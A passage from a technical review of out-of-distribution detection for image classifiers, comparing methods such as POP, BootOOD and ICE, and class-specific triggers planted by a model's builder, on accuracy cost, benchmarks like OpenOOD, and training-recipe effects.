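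The builder starts with a tree of the classes. In the CIFAR-10 tree, the branches for cats and horses meet at "animal", which puts the two classes at distance 2, while cats and trucks are at distance 3. Each distance d is converted to a similarity of 1/(d + 1), and a matrix decomposition finds prototypes whose cosines equal those similarities. POP adds two outlier prototypes at distance 4 from every class. Their cosine with each class is 0.20, compared with 0.25 between cats and trucks, so they are only slightly further from each class than its least similar known class is.

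The builder then freezes the last layer and trains the rest of the network. No training image has an outlier prototype as its label, so these prototypes serve only as wrong answers, and training moves the features away from them. A modified cross-entropy also penalises a mistake more heavily when the predicted class is far from the true class in the tree.

At test time, the detection score is the length of the feature vector times the highest logit. The formula doesn't exclude the outlier prototypes' logits from that maximum, but an operator should, because an image that matches an outlier prototype would otherwise get a high score and pass as familiar.

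| Familiar data | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, POP | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, POP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.79% | 16.53% | 89.90% | 96.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.63% | 47.82% | 78.52% | 84.00% |
| ImageNet-200 | 42.73% | 37.31% | 87.17% | 88.70% |

These results are for ResNet-18, and the ordinary network uses softmax confidence. The gain shrinks on the datasets with more classes and disappears on some of the hardest images. When a network trained on CIFAR-100 was given CIFAR-10 photos, POP's AUROC was 76.7%, compared with 78.5% for the ordinary network. POP also scored slightly lower on SSB-hard, a collection of classes similar to those in ImageNet.

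The outlier prototypes account for only part of the improvement. In a breakdown of the CIFAR-10 results, freezing the last layer without them gave an FPR95 of 27.5%. Adding them lowered it to 23.9%, and adding the modified loss as well lowered it to 21.3%. That last figure should match the 16.5% in the main results, and Gong and colleagues don't explain the difference. The class tree matters more, since using random prototypes gave an FPR95 of 63.1% on CIFAR-100, worse than ordinary training.

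The 2024 version of the paper lists very different settings for the larger datasets, with 60 outlier prototypes for CIFAR-100 and 40 for ImageNet-200. Anyone applying the method to new data would have to search for a suitable number of prototypes.

Neither version reports clean accuracy on these datasets. The caption of the CIFAR-10 table lists it as a measure, but the table has no column for it. The only clean accuracy given is 99.7%, in a toy example with three classes, where every version of the network did equally well. It is therefore impossible to tell how much freezing the last layer reduces clean accuracy on these datasets.

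### Shorter features between the classes

*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate head on artificial outliers made from features. It relies on a regularity called neural collapse. Late in training, the features of each class cluster tightly around their mean, and all the class means end up at about the same distance m from a common centre.

A mixture of two classes then falls closer to the centre than either. With C classes and mixing shares λ and 1 − λ, its distance is

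m × √(1 − 2λ(1 − λ) × C/(C − 1))

This is two-thirds of m for an equal mixture of two CIFAR-10 classes. BootOOD treats such mixtures as outliers, on the assumption that an image of an unknown but related class will also fall between known classes.

The builder trains an ordinary classifier until neural collapse occurs, which takes about 70 passes through the data on CIFAR-10. Training then continues with the extra head, which sorts mixtures into several shells inside the usual distance. Two further penalties pull the mixtures toward those shells and away from the directions of the known classes. The main classifier keeps its usual loss. The operator discards the head before use, so the head only shapes the features, whereas PreLoad's extra class produces the warning itself.

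The published equations don't quite match this description. They rescale each mixture to length 1 before measuring its distance from the centre, which removes the shortening that the argument depends on. They also draw the target shell at random, so the head can't infer the correct shell from the mixture. Still, removing the shell losses reduced AUROC on CIFAR-100 by about 4%, so some version of them evidently helps.

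| Familiar data | Detection score | AUROC, BootOOD | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, BootOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | feature length | 92.40% | 95.22% | 95.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | entropy | 83.09% | 77.19% | 78.89% |
| ImageNet-200 | softmax confidence | 84.16% | 86.37% | 86.60% |

These tests again use ResNet-18, and all the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. An ordinary network reached 87.7% on CIFAR-10 with softmax confidence and 81.6% on CIFAR-100 with the highest logit. In the POP experiments, an ordinary ResNet-18 averaged 82.9% on the two sources of unfamiliar images used to test BootOOD on ImageNet-200. The gains outside CIFAR-10 are therefore small, but accuracy does not fall.

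Outlier exposure did better than BootOOD on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 94.1%, but its accuracy of 94.2% was a point below that of ordinary training. In the PreLoad experiments, however, it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.6 points, so its effect on accuracy evidently depends on the details of training.

The choice of score is the weakest part of BootOOD. Entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes, worked best on CIFAR-100. Feature length, which the method is designed to control, had an AUROC of 43.1% there, worse than chance. This seems to conflict with the researchers' own plot of CIFAR-100 features, in which familiar images have clearly longer ones. Wang, Qin and colleagues say they chose each score using validation images from the familiar classes alone, but such images can't show which score separates them from unfamiliar ones. Using the score chosen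 for CIFAR-10 on CIFAR-100 would have produced a useless detector.

### What a builder needs for each approach

| Method | Outlier images | Extra work in training | Passes per test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-specific triggers | none | triggers on a fifth of each batch | N + 1, or 2 with the backdoor logit alone |
| Outlier exposure and PreLoad | a large collection | a batch of outliers at each step | 1 |
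| Damaged training images | none | pixel effects and a damaged copy of each image | 1 |
| Background regions | none | 10 to 30 passes of fine-tuning | 1 |
| POP | none | a class tree and a frozen last layer | 1 |
| BootOOD | none | training past neural collapse, then a second phase | 1 |

Like four of the methods above, triggers don't require the builder to collect outliers. They also add little computation to training, because the triggered images replace clean ones in the batch. Outlier exposure roughly doubles the computation in each step if the outlier batch is as large as the familiar one. POP adds very little, and in a timing test on CIFAR-10 it trained in 9 seconds, compared with 65 for NPOS.

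The difference is much larger at test time, when a class-trigger detector for CIFAR-100 would need 101 passes per image with the combined score, while every alternative here needs one. This is a strong reason to try the alternatives first in a system that processes many images.

Some of these methods wouldn't transfer easily to the problem that class-specific triggers were designed for. A generator leaves traces all over an image, so there is no separate object to destroy or background to suppress. Outlier exposure and an extra class avoid this limitation because a builder could use images from spare generators as outliers. However, those images would come from existing generators, and the detector has to recognise images from future ones.

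Methods without a trigger also leave the builder with nothing to keep secret. With triggers, the builder has to store the patterns, give them to whoever runs the classifier, and consider what an outsider could do with a copy.

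## Measuring and limiting the loss of clean accuracy

When Wang and colleagues planted class-specific triggers in the *BOSC* face-editing classifiers, clean accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Their experiments don't show what caused the loss.

### Where the loss can come from

One possible cause of the lost accuracy is that the classifier trains on fewer clean images. With the *BOSC* settings, triggered images replace about a fifth of each batch, so 15 passes through the data contain only as many clean images as 12 ordinary passes.

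No one seems to have measured this effect for triggers, but a detector of objects in street scenes provides indirect evidence. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) replaces some familiar objects in the training images with artificial outliers and adds a class for them. Average precision, which measures how well a detector finds and labels objects, fell from 35.8 to 32.3 for bicycles and from 16.6 to 13.4 for trailers, both of which are rare in the data. Buses are rare too, but the method never replaced them, and they lost only 0.7 points. The extra class competes with buses as it does with every other class, so the replaced examples probably account for more of the loss in bicycles and trailers than the extra class does, although this comparison relies on buses alone.

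Training can also pull the same features in opposite directions. A clean image of class 2 raises the class 2 logit, while the same image with its matching trigger lowers it. Suppose the network can't yet see the faint cartoon, so the two images look identical to it. The loss is then lowest when the network's confidence in class 2 equals that label's share of the total weight. With about 26 clean images, three matching triggers and three mismatched ones, and a loss weight of 0.1, that share is

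(26 + 0.3) / (26 + 0.3 + 0.3) ≈ 99%

The conflict would therefore lower confidence slightly but rarely change a label. If the loss weight were 1, the share would fall to about 90%, and the labels of borderline images would be more likely to change. The conflict should fade as the network learns to recognize the cartoons.

This explanation is conjecture for class-specific triggers, and some evidence from ordinary backdoors counts against it. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which the gradients of the backdoor task and the clean task were orthogonal, meaning that a small step on one hardly affects the other. But the gradients for a class-specific trigger may overlap more with those of the clean task, because the classifier has to use the picture under the trigger, which an ordinary backdoor doesn't require.

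A trigger that resembles the features of a class could reduce clean accuracy more, which is why *BOSC* uses cartoons as triggers. Attacks that plant a trigger by changing only labels illustrate this risk, because their trigger has to be a feature that ordinary images already contain. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) found that, averaged over six datasets, earlier attacks of this kind with more reliable triggers lost more clean accuracy. These attacks also teach the network false labels for unaltered images, so a builder's cartoons should reduce clean accuracy less.

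The best-established cause of lost clean accuracy is leaving the added pattern on the image that the network classifies, as in the tests of that pattern. Having the network classify the clean image instead avoids this loss entirely.

### A fair comparison

To measure the cost of a planted signal, a builder needs a comparison in which nothing else differs:

1. Train the same architecture with and without the signal, using the same augmentation and the same number of weight updates. If the trigger network uses mixup, the baseline should too.
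2. Train another baseline on only as many clean images as the trigger network sees. The gap between the two baselines shows the cost of the missing examples.
3. Repeat every training run with at least five random seeds.
4. Measure accuracy on all familiar test images before rejecting any.
5. Measure OSCR after rejection, and report the correct classification rate at the threshold that the system will use.

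Training a trigger network and its baseline with the same recipe matters because the recipe affects detection as well as accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared networks trained in different ways and found that detection, averaged over many detection scores, first improved as accuracy rose and then got worse. If the recipes differ, the trigger network could therefore do better or worse than its baseline for reasons unrelated to the triggers.

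In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with each of four losses under one benchmark's rules and reported accuracy alongside AUROC. Three of the losses gave similar accuracy, and ordinary cross-entropy gave the most consistent detection. Nobody has published such a controlled comparison for class-specific triggers.

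The expected loss is small, so measuring it requires repeated runs. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With one run of each network, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.42 points, so a gap of 0.6 could easily be chance. Five runs of each reduce the standard error to 0.19.

Even a careful measurement on the standard test set can miss a loss of accuracy on other images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested a ResNet-18 on images of known classes whose appearance had changed. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these images by over 10%, presumably because the network had learned to be uncertain about anything unusual. Trigger training might do less harm, since it doesn't teach the network to give low confidence, but this needs testing too.

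### Why accuracy near 100% can hide a cost

A classifier mislabels an image only when another class's logit exceeds the correct class's. Suppose trigger training reduces the correct class's lead by 4 logits. An image that had a lead of 3 is now misclassified, but one that had a lead of 10 is still classified correctly. If the classes are easy to tell apart, nearly every image has a wide lead, so accuracy barely changes.

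This may have happened in the generator tests, where errors rose from 1 to 9 among 30,000 familiar images, but nine errors are too few for a firm conclusion. The builder could use a harder task and also compare the average cross-entropy on clean test images, which rises as leads narrow even when no predicted label changes. With two classes, reducing a lead from 10 to 6 makes the cross-entropy about 55 times larger.

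### When better detection outweighs lower accuracy

A model with lower clean accuracy can still make fewer mistakes overall if it rejects more unfamiliar inputs. In an invented example, with accuracy figures close to those of the face-editing tests, two models each receive 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar. Both models accept 95% of the 900 familiar inputs, or 855.

| | Without the signal | With the signal |
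|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| Unfamiliar inputs caught | 50% | 60% |
| Familiar inputs accepted but mislabelled | 28.2 | 33.3 |
| Unfamiliar inputs accepted | 50 | 40 |
| Total accepted errors | 78.2 | 73.3 |

The signal adds about 5 errors on familiar inputs and removes 10 on unfamiliar ones. If only 20 of the 1,000 inputs were unfamiliar, it would add 5.6 errors and remove 2, so the system would make fewer errors without it.

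The two models break even when the share of unfamiliar inputs is

u = aΔ / (aΔ + G)

Here, a is the share of familiar inputs accepted, Δ is the loss of accuracy, and G is the increase in the share of unfamiliar inputs caught. In the example, u = 0.95 × 0.006 / (0.95 × 0.006 + 0.10), or about 5.4%.

This calculation assumes that accuracy is the same among accepted inputs as among all familiar ones. In practice, a good detection score also rejects many of the images the classifier would mislabel. If this halved the error rate among accepted inputs for both models, the break-even share would fall to 2.8%. The builder can avoid the assumption by counting errors among accepted inputs directly.

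The formula also weights all errors equally. If accepting an unfamiliar input does five times as much harm as mislabelling a familiar one, G is multiplied by five and the break-even share falls to 1.1%. That ratio could be realistic for a medical system that mistakes an unknown disease for a harmless one.

### Evidence from ownership triggers

There is more evidence about accuracy from triggers that prove who owns a model, because researchers have tested them on many networks. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of planting them in CIFAR-10 classifiers. The study used 200 trigger images of four types: photos with added noise, photos with added text, pictures of house numbers, and photos altered slightly to mislead a network. The network learned either one label for all 200 images or several labels.

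The unmarked ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 87.86%, and the unmarked small vision transformer had 77.06%, both trained with the same settings as the marked networks. The table averages each scheme's results over the trigger types and labelling rules tested.

| Scheme | Accuracy, ResNet-18 | Change in points | Accuracy, transformer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | 87.66% | −0.20 | 79.14% | +2.08 |
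| APP | 87.69% | −0.17 | 77.79% | +0.73 |
| Certified | 87.51% | −0.35 | 75.93% | −1.13 |
| ROWBACK | 85.47% | −2.39 | not tested | – |
| EWE | 82.15% | −5.71 | not tested | – |

Adi, the scheme from *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, simply mixes the trigger images into the training data. It barely reduced clean accuracy on ResNet-18. The 2-point rise on the transformer probably reflects variation between runs rather than a benefit of the triggers, since 200 mislabelled images provide no useful information about the ten classes. If so, the other changes in that column are also uncertain.

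Ngo and colleagues attribute ROWBACK's drop in clean accuracy to its training method, which updates different layers at different times. EWE makes the network represent trigger images and ordinary images in similar ways, so that a thief can't remove the trigger without damaging the classifier. Its drop of almost 6 points suggests that class-specific triggers could also reduce accuracy, since they too tie the reaction to the features of ordinary classes. However, they don't use EWE's additional loss term, and the drop in the face-editing tests was about a tenth as large.

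The transformer results also partly support the concern about triggers that resemble class features. With APP and a single label, accuracy was 79.03% for photos with added text but 75.86% for the slightly altered photos, which look like ordinary members of their class but have a false label. However, with the certified scheme, house numbers lowered accuracy nearly as much as the altered photos did, so resemblance can't fully explain the loss.

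Other ownership studies mostly report small changes in accuracy. *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports accuracy within half a point of the baseline, but also a rise from about 65% to 69% on Tiny ImageNet. A gain that large suggests that the marked and unmarked networks differed in more than the watermark.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, planted triggers in datasets for contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise altered versions of the same image without labels. They tested four kinds of trigger with four training methods. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, accuracy was mostly within 2 points of the clean baseline. But with a small patch trigger and the SimSiam training method, it fell from 43.26% to 39.14%, and from 48.62% to 40.46% after further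 training on labelled images. The patch also failed to produce a usable ownership signal on that dataset, so a trigger can lower accuracy even when the network doesn't learn the intended reaction.

These ownership triggers all have an easier task than the triggers in *BOSC*. They only have to produce a recognisable response, often from few examples, and don't have to work differently on each class. The small accuracy losses in most ownership studies are therefore encouraging, but they may understate the loss from triggers like those in *BOSC*.

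### Outlier training that preserves accuracy

Losing accuracy isn't an unavoidable price of better detection. Wu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Towards In-Distribution Compatible Out-of-Distribution Detection*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2023, designed a form of outlier exposure to avoid interfering with familiar features. They identify three problems in earlier methods:

- **Contradictory gradients.** Outlier exposure raises the logits of unlikely classes on outliers, and energy training raises the logits of wrong classes on familiar images. Both conflict with ordinary classification, which raises only the correct class's logit.
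- **False likelihood.** A logit measures how far an image lies on one side of a boundary, not how close it is to typical members of the class. An outlier far beyond all the cats can have a higher cat logit than a typical cat.
- **Distribution shift.** Outlier exposure moves the features of outliers toward the space between classes. On the way, they can mix with familiar features.

Their method, ICE, replaces the last layer with a score based on distance from the centre of each class:

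hₖ(z) = −(z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

Here z is the image's feature vector, μₖ is the learned centre of class k, and Σ is a learned matrix that describes how features spread around the centres. The score hₖ is 0 at the centre of class k and falls with distance from it. Besides the usual cross-entropy, training minimises −h_y for a familiar image of class y, which pulls the image toward its own centre. For an outlier, training minimises −log(1 − exp(max hₖ)), which pushes it away from the nearest centre. This outlier penalty is 2.35 when the highest score is −0.1 but only 0.007 when it is −5, so outliers that are already far away have little effect on the network.

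| Training | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax confidence | 95.11% | 56.03% | 76.01% | 80.01% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.88% | 4.03% | 75.82% | 31.84% |
| Energy training | 94.13% | 4.12% | 75.75% | 33.87% |
| ICE | 96.38% | 3.33% | 77.74% | 34.95% |

These networks used outliers from the start of training. ICE raised accuracy on both datasets, although its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 3 points worse than that of outlier exposure. Wu and colleagues believe the outliers gave the network useful new information. This is plausible, because the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which is also the original source of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The gain might therefore be smaller with less closely related outliers.

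On CIFAR-10, energy training reached 93.95% accuracy with the new last layer and 94.13% with the ordinary one. Switching to a loss without conflicting gradients, while keeping the ordinary layer, raised accuracy to 95.81%. This is the best experimental support for the idea that conflicting gradients reduce accuracy, although changing the loss may have had other effects. Removing the term that pulls familiar images toward their centres lowered ICE's accuracy to 90.44%.

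Later work has tried other ways to reduce the conflict between classification and detection. *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gradient Aligned Context Optimization* (Tong, Song and Lai, 2024) uses gradient projection, which removes the part of one gradient that works against another. If the classification step is (1, 0) and the detection step is (−0.5, 1), projection changes the detection step to (0, 1), which no longer undoes part of the classification step.

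*AOE* (2026) labels the outliers with a smoothed version of the network's own predictions instead of equal probabilities. Dividing the truck logits of −1, −4 and −5 by 5, for example, would give a target of 50.0% cat, 27.5% dog and 22.5% horse. This target requires a smaller change to the network than a target of one-third each.

The problem of lost clean accuracy isn't fully solved. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that averaging weights from different points in training gave only 69.94% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with outlier exposure. Correcting the averaged weights raised this to 72.69%, but plain fine-tuning still had the highest accuracy. None of these methods uses planted triggers, so a builder would have to adapt them.

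### Adjustments open to a builder

**Signal strength.** A stronger trigger can reduce clean accuracy less than a fainter one. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks to separate two CIFAR-10 classes, with a small trigger in the corner of 5% of the training images. Averaged over 25 runs, clean accuracy rose as the training trigger became stronger. A strong trigger makes the mislabelled images easy to separate, so the network fits them with less distortion of its ordinary boundary.

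For a simpler linear model, they proved that the learned response to the trigger varies with its strength α roughly as

response = Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C depend on the data. With all three set to 1, the response is 0.40 at α = 0.5, peaks at 0.50 when α = 1, and falls back to 0.40 at α = 2. Too strong a training trigger therefore produces a weak reaction to a test trigger of fixed strength.

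The result may not carry over to class-specific triggers. The proof assumes that the trigger is unrelated to the class features, while *BOSC* needs the classifier to respond to the two together. *BOSC*'s cartoon triggers also replace part of the image, so a stronger trigger hides more of it. A builder could try trigger strengths of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and measure accuracy and OSCR at each.

**Tainting ratio.** Putting triggers on a smaller share of each batch leaves more clean images but gives the network fewer examples of each class-trigger pair. The builder can avoid this trade-off by keeping the full batch of clean images and adding triggered copies to it. Adding six copies to a batch of 32 takes about 19% more computation.

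Lowering the loss weight on the triggered images reduces their influence on training without changing the number of clean images. If the weight is too low, the network may not learn to react to the trigger.

The backdoor class normally competes with the ordinary classes in the same softmax. A separate output head for the trigger reaction, like the one Wang and colleagues used for artificial outliers in *BootOOD*, would end that competition. The two tasks would still share the earlier layers. The builder could protect accuracy completely by stopping the trigger loss from changing those layers, but the head would then have to detect the reaction from features the network learned for another purpose.

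Labelling the clean image can't recover accuracy lost in training, but the builder could use two passes, one through an ordinary classifier for the label and one through the trigger-trained network for the detection score only. Clean accuracy before rejection would then equal the ordinary classifier's. In the invented example, this would reduce accepted errors from 73 to about 68 if the same share of inputs were accepted.

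The system would still need N + 1 passes, one through the ordinary classifier and N through the trigger network. However, the builder would have to train and store two networks, and the system would probably reject some familiar images on which the networks disagree.

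## Testing whether the gain holds on other data and architectures

So far, only one research group has tested class-specific triggers, using one network and pictures of faces, so it is unclear whether the gain would carry over to X-rays or road scenes. It may not, since several other detection methods that worked well in their inventors' tests did worse than plain softmax confidence elsewhere.

A convincing test would change the training data, because a method can depend on the number of classes or on how different they look. It would include unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the known classes and ones that obviously don't. It would use at least two architectures, since the values used to compute a detection score differ in size and spread between them. It would also vary the training recipe (the augmentation, loss and schedule) and repeat every run with several random seeds.

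### Near and far inputs in OpenOOD

The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) standardises some of these choices by dividing unfamiliar images into near and far groups. Near images show new classes but otherwise look like the training data, while far images also differ obviously in style or source. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, a small photo of a bottle is near and a photo of a house number is far.

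Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, fixed the datasets for each group:

| Familiar data | Near | Far | Outliers for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | digits, house numbers, textures, scenes | 20 other Tiny ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | digits, house numbers, textures, scenes | 20 other Tiny ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet, 200 or 1,000 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O | other OpenImage-O images |

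The protocol has three steps:

1. Train the network three times. The standard network is a ResNet-18, except on the full ImageNet, where Zhang and colleagues use ready-made networks and a single run.
2. Choose the detector's settings on validation images, using the separate outliers in the last column.
3. Report clean accuracy, and average AUROC separately over the near and the far datasets.

Zhang and colleagues also removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scenes that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. Otherwise, a detector that correctly accepted a photo of a cat would be marked wrong because the photo came from a dataset treated as unfamiliar.

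Using separate outliers for tuning avoids a problem that probably affected the added pattern, which its inventors seem to have tuned and tested on the same collections. The separation is incomplete for CIFAR, because the tuning outliers and part of the near test both come from Tiny ImageNet, although their classes differ. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues classed datasets as near if they were harder for existing detectors and far if they were easier, but different images might be hard for a detector that uses a planted signal.

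No method led on every dataset. This table gives the AUROC of three detectors that need no retraining:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.03% | 90.73% | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| Distance to nearest training images | 90.64% | 92.96% | 71.10% | 90.18% |
| ASH | 75.27% | 78.49% | 78.17% | 95.74% |

ASH removes or rescales values inside the network before computing a score. It had the best AUROC of the three on ImageNet and by far the worst on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet tests used a larger network, a ResNet-50, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the data and how much to the architecture.

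The gains from training methods can vary just as much between datasets. Compared with softmax confidence on an ordinary network, outlier exposure raised the near AUROC by 8.0 points on CIFAR-100 but only 1.5 points on ImageNet-200, where the far AUROC fell by 1.1 points.

OpenOOD v1.5 also has a harder setting, which adds familiar classes with a changed appearance, such as blurred photos, that the detector should still accept. Zhang and colleagues found this difficult for every method they tried. In similar tests of class-specific triggers on retrained generators, the score also often treated a known class as unfamiliar.

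### One network trained in 56 ways

OpenOOD mostly holds the recipe constant. *One Model, Many Behaviors*, a January 2026 study by Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, does the opposite. It compares 56 networks that all have the ResNet-50 architecture and all learned from ImageNet, but with different training recipes:

- 1 used the original recipe.
- 15 used adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist images altered to mislead it.
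- 22 used various kinds of augmentation.
- 7 used contrastive or self-supervised learning, which first learns features by comparing images.
- 10 used modern recipes designed for high accuracy.
- 1 had random filters that never changed during training.

Krumpl and colleagues tested each network with 21 detectors that required no retraining. None of the recipes was designed to improve detection. The eight unfamiliar datasets were the five that OpenOOD uses for ImageNet, two sets of simple greyscale images (handwritten digits and clothing), and a set of artificial images.

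Researchers often assume that a more accurate classifier is also a better detector. Across the 56 networks, detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the original recipe, 76.2%, and then declined. The table shows some of the networks, with AUROC averaged over all detectors and datasets:

| Recipe | Clean accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, strongest | 54.55% | 70.62% |
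| Adversarial training, weaker | 70.50% | 85.99% |
| Original | 76.19% | 89.07% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.13% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% |
| timm A1 | 80.14% | 84.65% |
| timm A1h | 80.15% | 75.69% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.33% |

AUROC only loosely follows a rise and then a fall as accuracy increases. Most of the rise comes from the adversarially trained networks, so it may reflect the strength of that training more than accuracy itself. Above 76.2% accuracy, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC is only −0.08. AugMix, which blends several altered versions of one image, slightly improved both accuracy and detection. The timm A1 and A1h recipes gave almost identical accuracy, but their AUROCs differed by 9 points. Detection evidently suffers from some methods of raising accuracy rather than from higher accuracy itself.

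Krumpl and colleagues traced the damage to the network's features. MixUp blends two images and their labels. CutMix pastes part of one image into another. TorchVision 2 uses both, along with softened labels and other changes. All three recipes compress the features and narrow the range of the highest logits, so the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. ReAct suffers badly because the large values it caps change. On iNaturalist photos, its false positive rate rose from 16.8% with the original recipe to 88.6% with TorchVision 2. (This should be the share of familiar images rejected when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.)

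Class-specific triggers gained 7.6 points of AUROC from their own version of mixup, whereas ordinary MixUp lowered AUROC on ImageNet by 5 points. These results are compatible because the trigger method's version is fainter and leaves the label unchanged, but mixup doesn't always help detection. In OpenOOD's ImageNet-200 results, a related recipe called RegMixup raised the near-OOD AUROC of softmax confidence from 83.3% to 84.1% but lowered that of ASH from 82.4% to 79.4%.

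Krumpl and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained:

| Factor | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Kind of unfamiliar input | 34% |
| Pairing of recipe and detector | 21% |
| Recipe alone | 10% |
| Detector alone | 7% |
| Other combinations and unexplained | 28% |

The second row measures how much better or worse a recipe and a detector do together than their separate averages predict. This combined effect is three times as large as the effect of the detector alone, and it grew to about a third when the researchers left out the near images, which are hard for every detector.

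No detector was best throughout. SCALE, which rescales values inside the network, had the best average rank, at only 5.2 out of 21. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, averaged 6.5 and varied less between recipes. Many of the detectors that change internal values did best or nearly best with the original recipe, probably because their inventors developed them on it.

Softmax confidence separated correctly classified familiar images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, but the AUROC was only 67.7% for familiar images that the classifier got wrong. For GRAM, both figures were 89.7%. A trigger's combined score includes the predicted class's average logit, so it may also confuse difficult familiar images with unfamiliar ones. Reporting results separately for correctly classified and misclassified images would show whether the backdoor logit reduces that confusion.

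### What a single architecture can't show

Krumpl and colleagues used the same architecture, ResNet-50, for all 56 networks, so they can attribute the differences to training. But they can't say whether the same training recipes would help or harm another architecture. A detector that does well on all 56 networks might depend on something that every ResNet-50 has in common.

They ran a small check on four vision transformers. These were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection, and again the detectors that change internal values lost the most. So the problem isn't confined to ResNets, but four networks are too few to tell whether detection rises and falls with accuracy in the same way.

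All the networks in the study were trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes and resembles few specialised datasets. The study also lists only one result per recipe, so a small difference, such as AugMix's 0.65-point gain in AUROC, could be chance. The large drops are less likely to be chance, because several related recipes show them.

### Changing the loss

The loss is the part of the recipe that a trigger method changes most. Genç and colleagues compared four losses on three of OpenOOD's training sets, using a ResNet-18 and five runs of each:

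- **Cross-entropy** is the usual classification loss.
- **Prototype loss** pulls an image's features toward a learned centre for its class.
- **Triplet loss** takes one image, a second of the same class and a third of another class, and requires the third to be further from the first than the second is. With squared distances D, the loss is max(0, D(first, second) − D(first, third) + 1). Distances of 0.5 and 1.2 give a loss of 0.3.
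- **Average-precision loss** trains each class's score to rank images of that class above all others.

| Data | Loss | Clean accuracy | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 94.95% | 88.23% | 90.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | Prototype | 95.06% | 87.87% | 91.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Triplet | 93.56% | 88.85% | 92.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average precision | 94.93% | 88.80% | 92.34% |
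| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.10% | 80.94% | 80.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | Prototype | 78.18% | 79.95% | 79.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | Triplet | 69.00% | 76.95% | 80.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | Average precision | 77.21% | 79.32% | 77.68% |
| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.66% | 83.54% | 91.16% |
| ImageNet-200 | Prototype | 86.07% | 80.78% | 89.73% |
| ImageNet-200 | Triplet | 68.12% | 74.44% | 84.70% |
| ImageNet-200 | Average precision | 86.71% | 82.47% | 90.54% |

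Triplet and average-precision loss look like improvements when tested only on CIFAR-10. Triplet loss beats cross-entropy there by 0.6 points on near images and 1.3 on far ones, though it is less accurate. On ImageNet-200, it is 9 points worse than cross-entropy on near images and more than 18 points less accurate. Genç and colleagues suggest that informative triplets are harder to form when there are many classes. Class-specific triggers could have a similar difficulty, because each mismatched pairing gets fewer examples as the number of classes grows.

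Cross-entropy was the most consistent, but not by much. Its average over the six AUROC columns for the three datasets is 85.9%, compared with 85.2% for average-precision loss, 84.9% for prototype loss and 82.9% for triplet loss.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the loss, because the detection score changed too. The triplet network used the distance to the nearest training image, while the others used softmax confidence or entropy. Genç and colleagues therefore describe their results as comparisons between combinations of loss and score. The same caution applies to triggers, which also change both the loss and the score. Genç and colleagues didn't measure FPR95 or try a second architecture.

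### When all the training images come from one domain

CIFAR and ImageNet contain many kinds of scene, but a pathology classifier may be trained only on images of stained tissue. Ordinary training can remove the information such a classifier would need to recognise even an input as different as a photo of a truck as unfamiliar.

Features shared by every training image don't help a network tell the classes apart. For example, two numbers might describe each image. The first is +1 or −1 depending on the type of tissue, and the second is 0 for microscope slides and larger for anything else. The training images are all slides, so the network can ignore the second number and still classify every one of them correctly. A truck photo with the values (0.9, 10) is far from all the slides, but a network that keeps only the first number places it 0.1 away from a known type of tissue.

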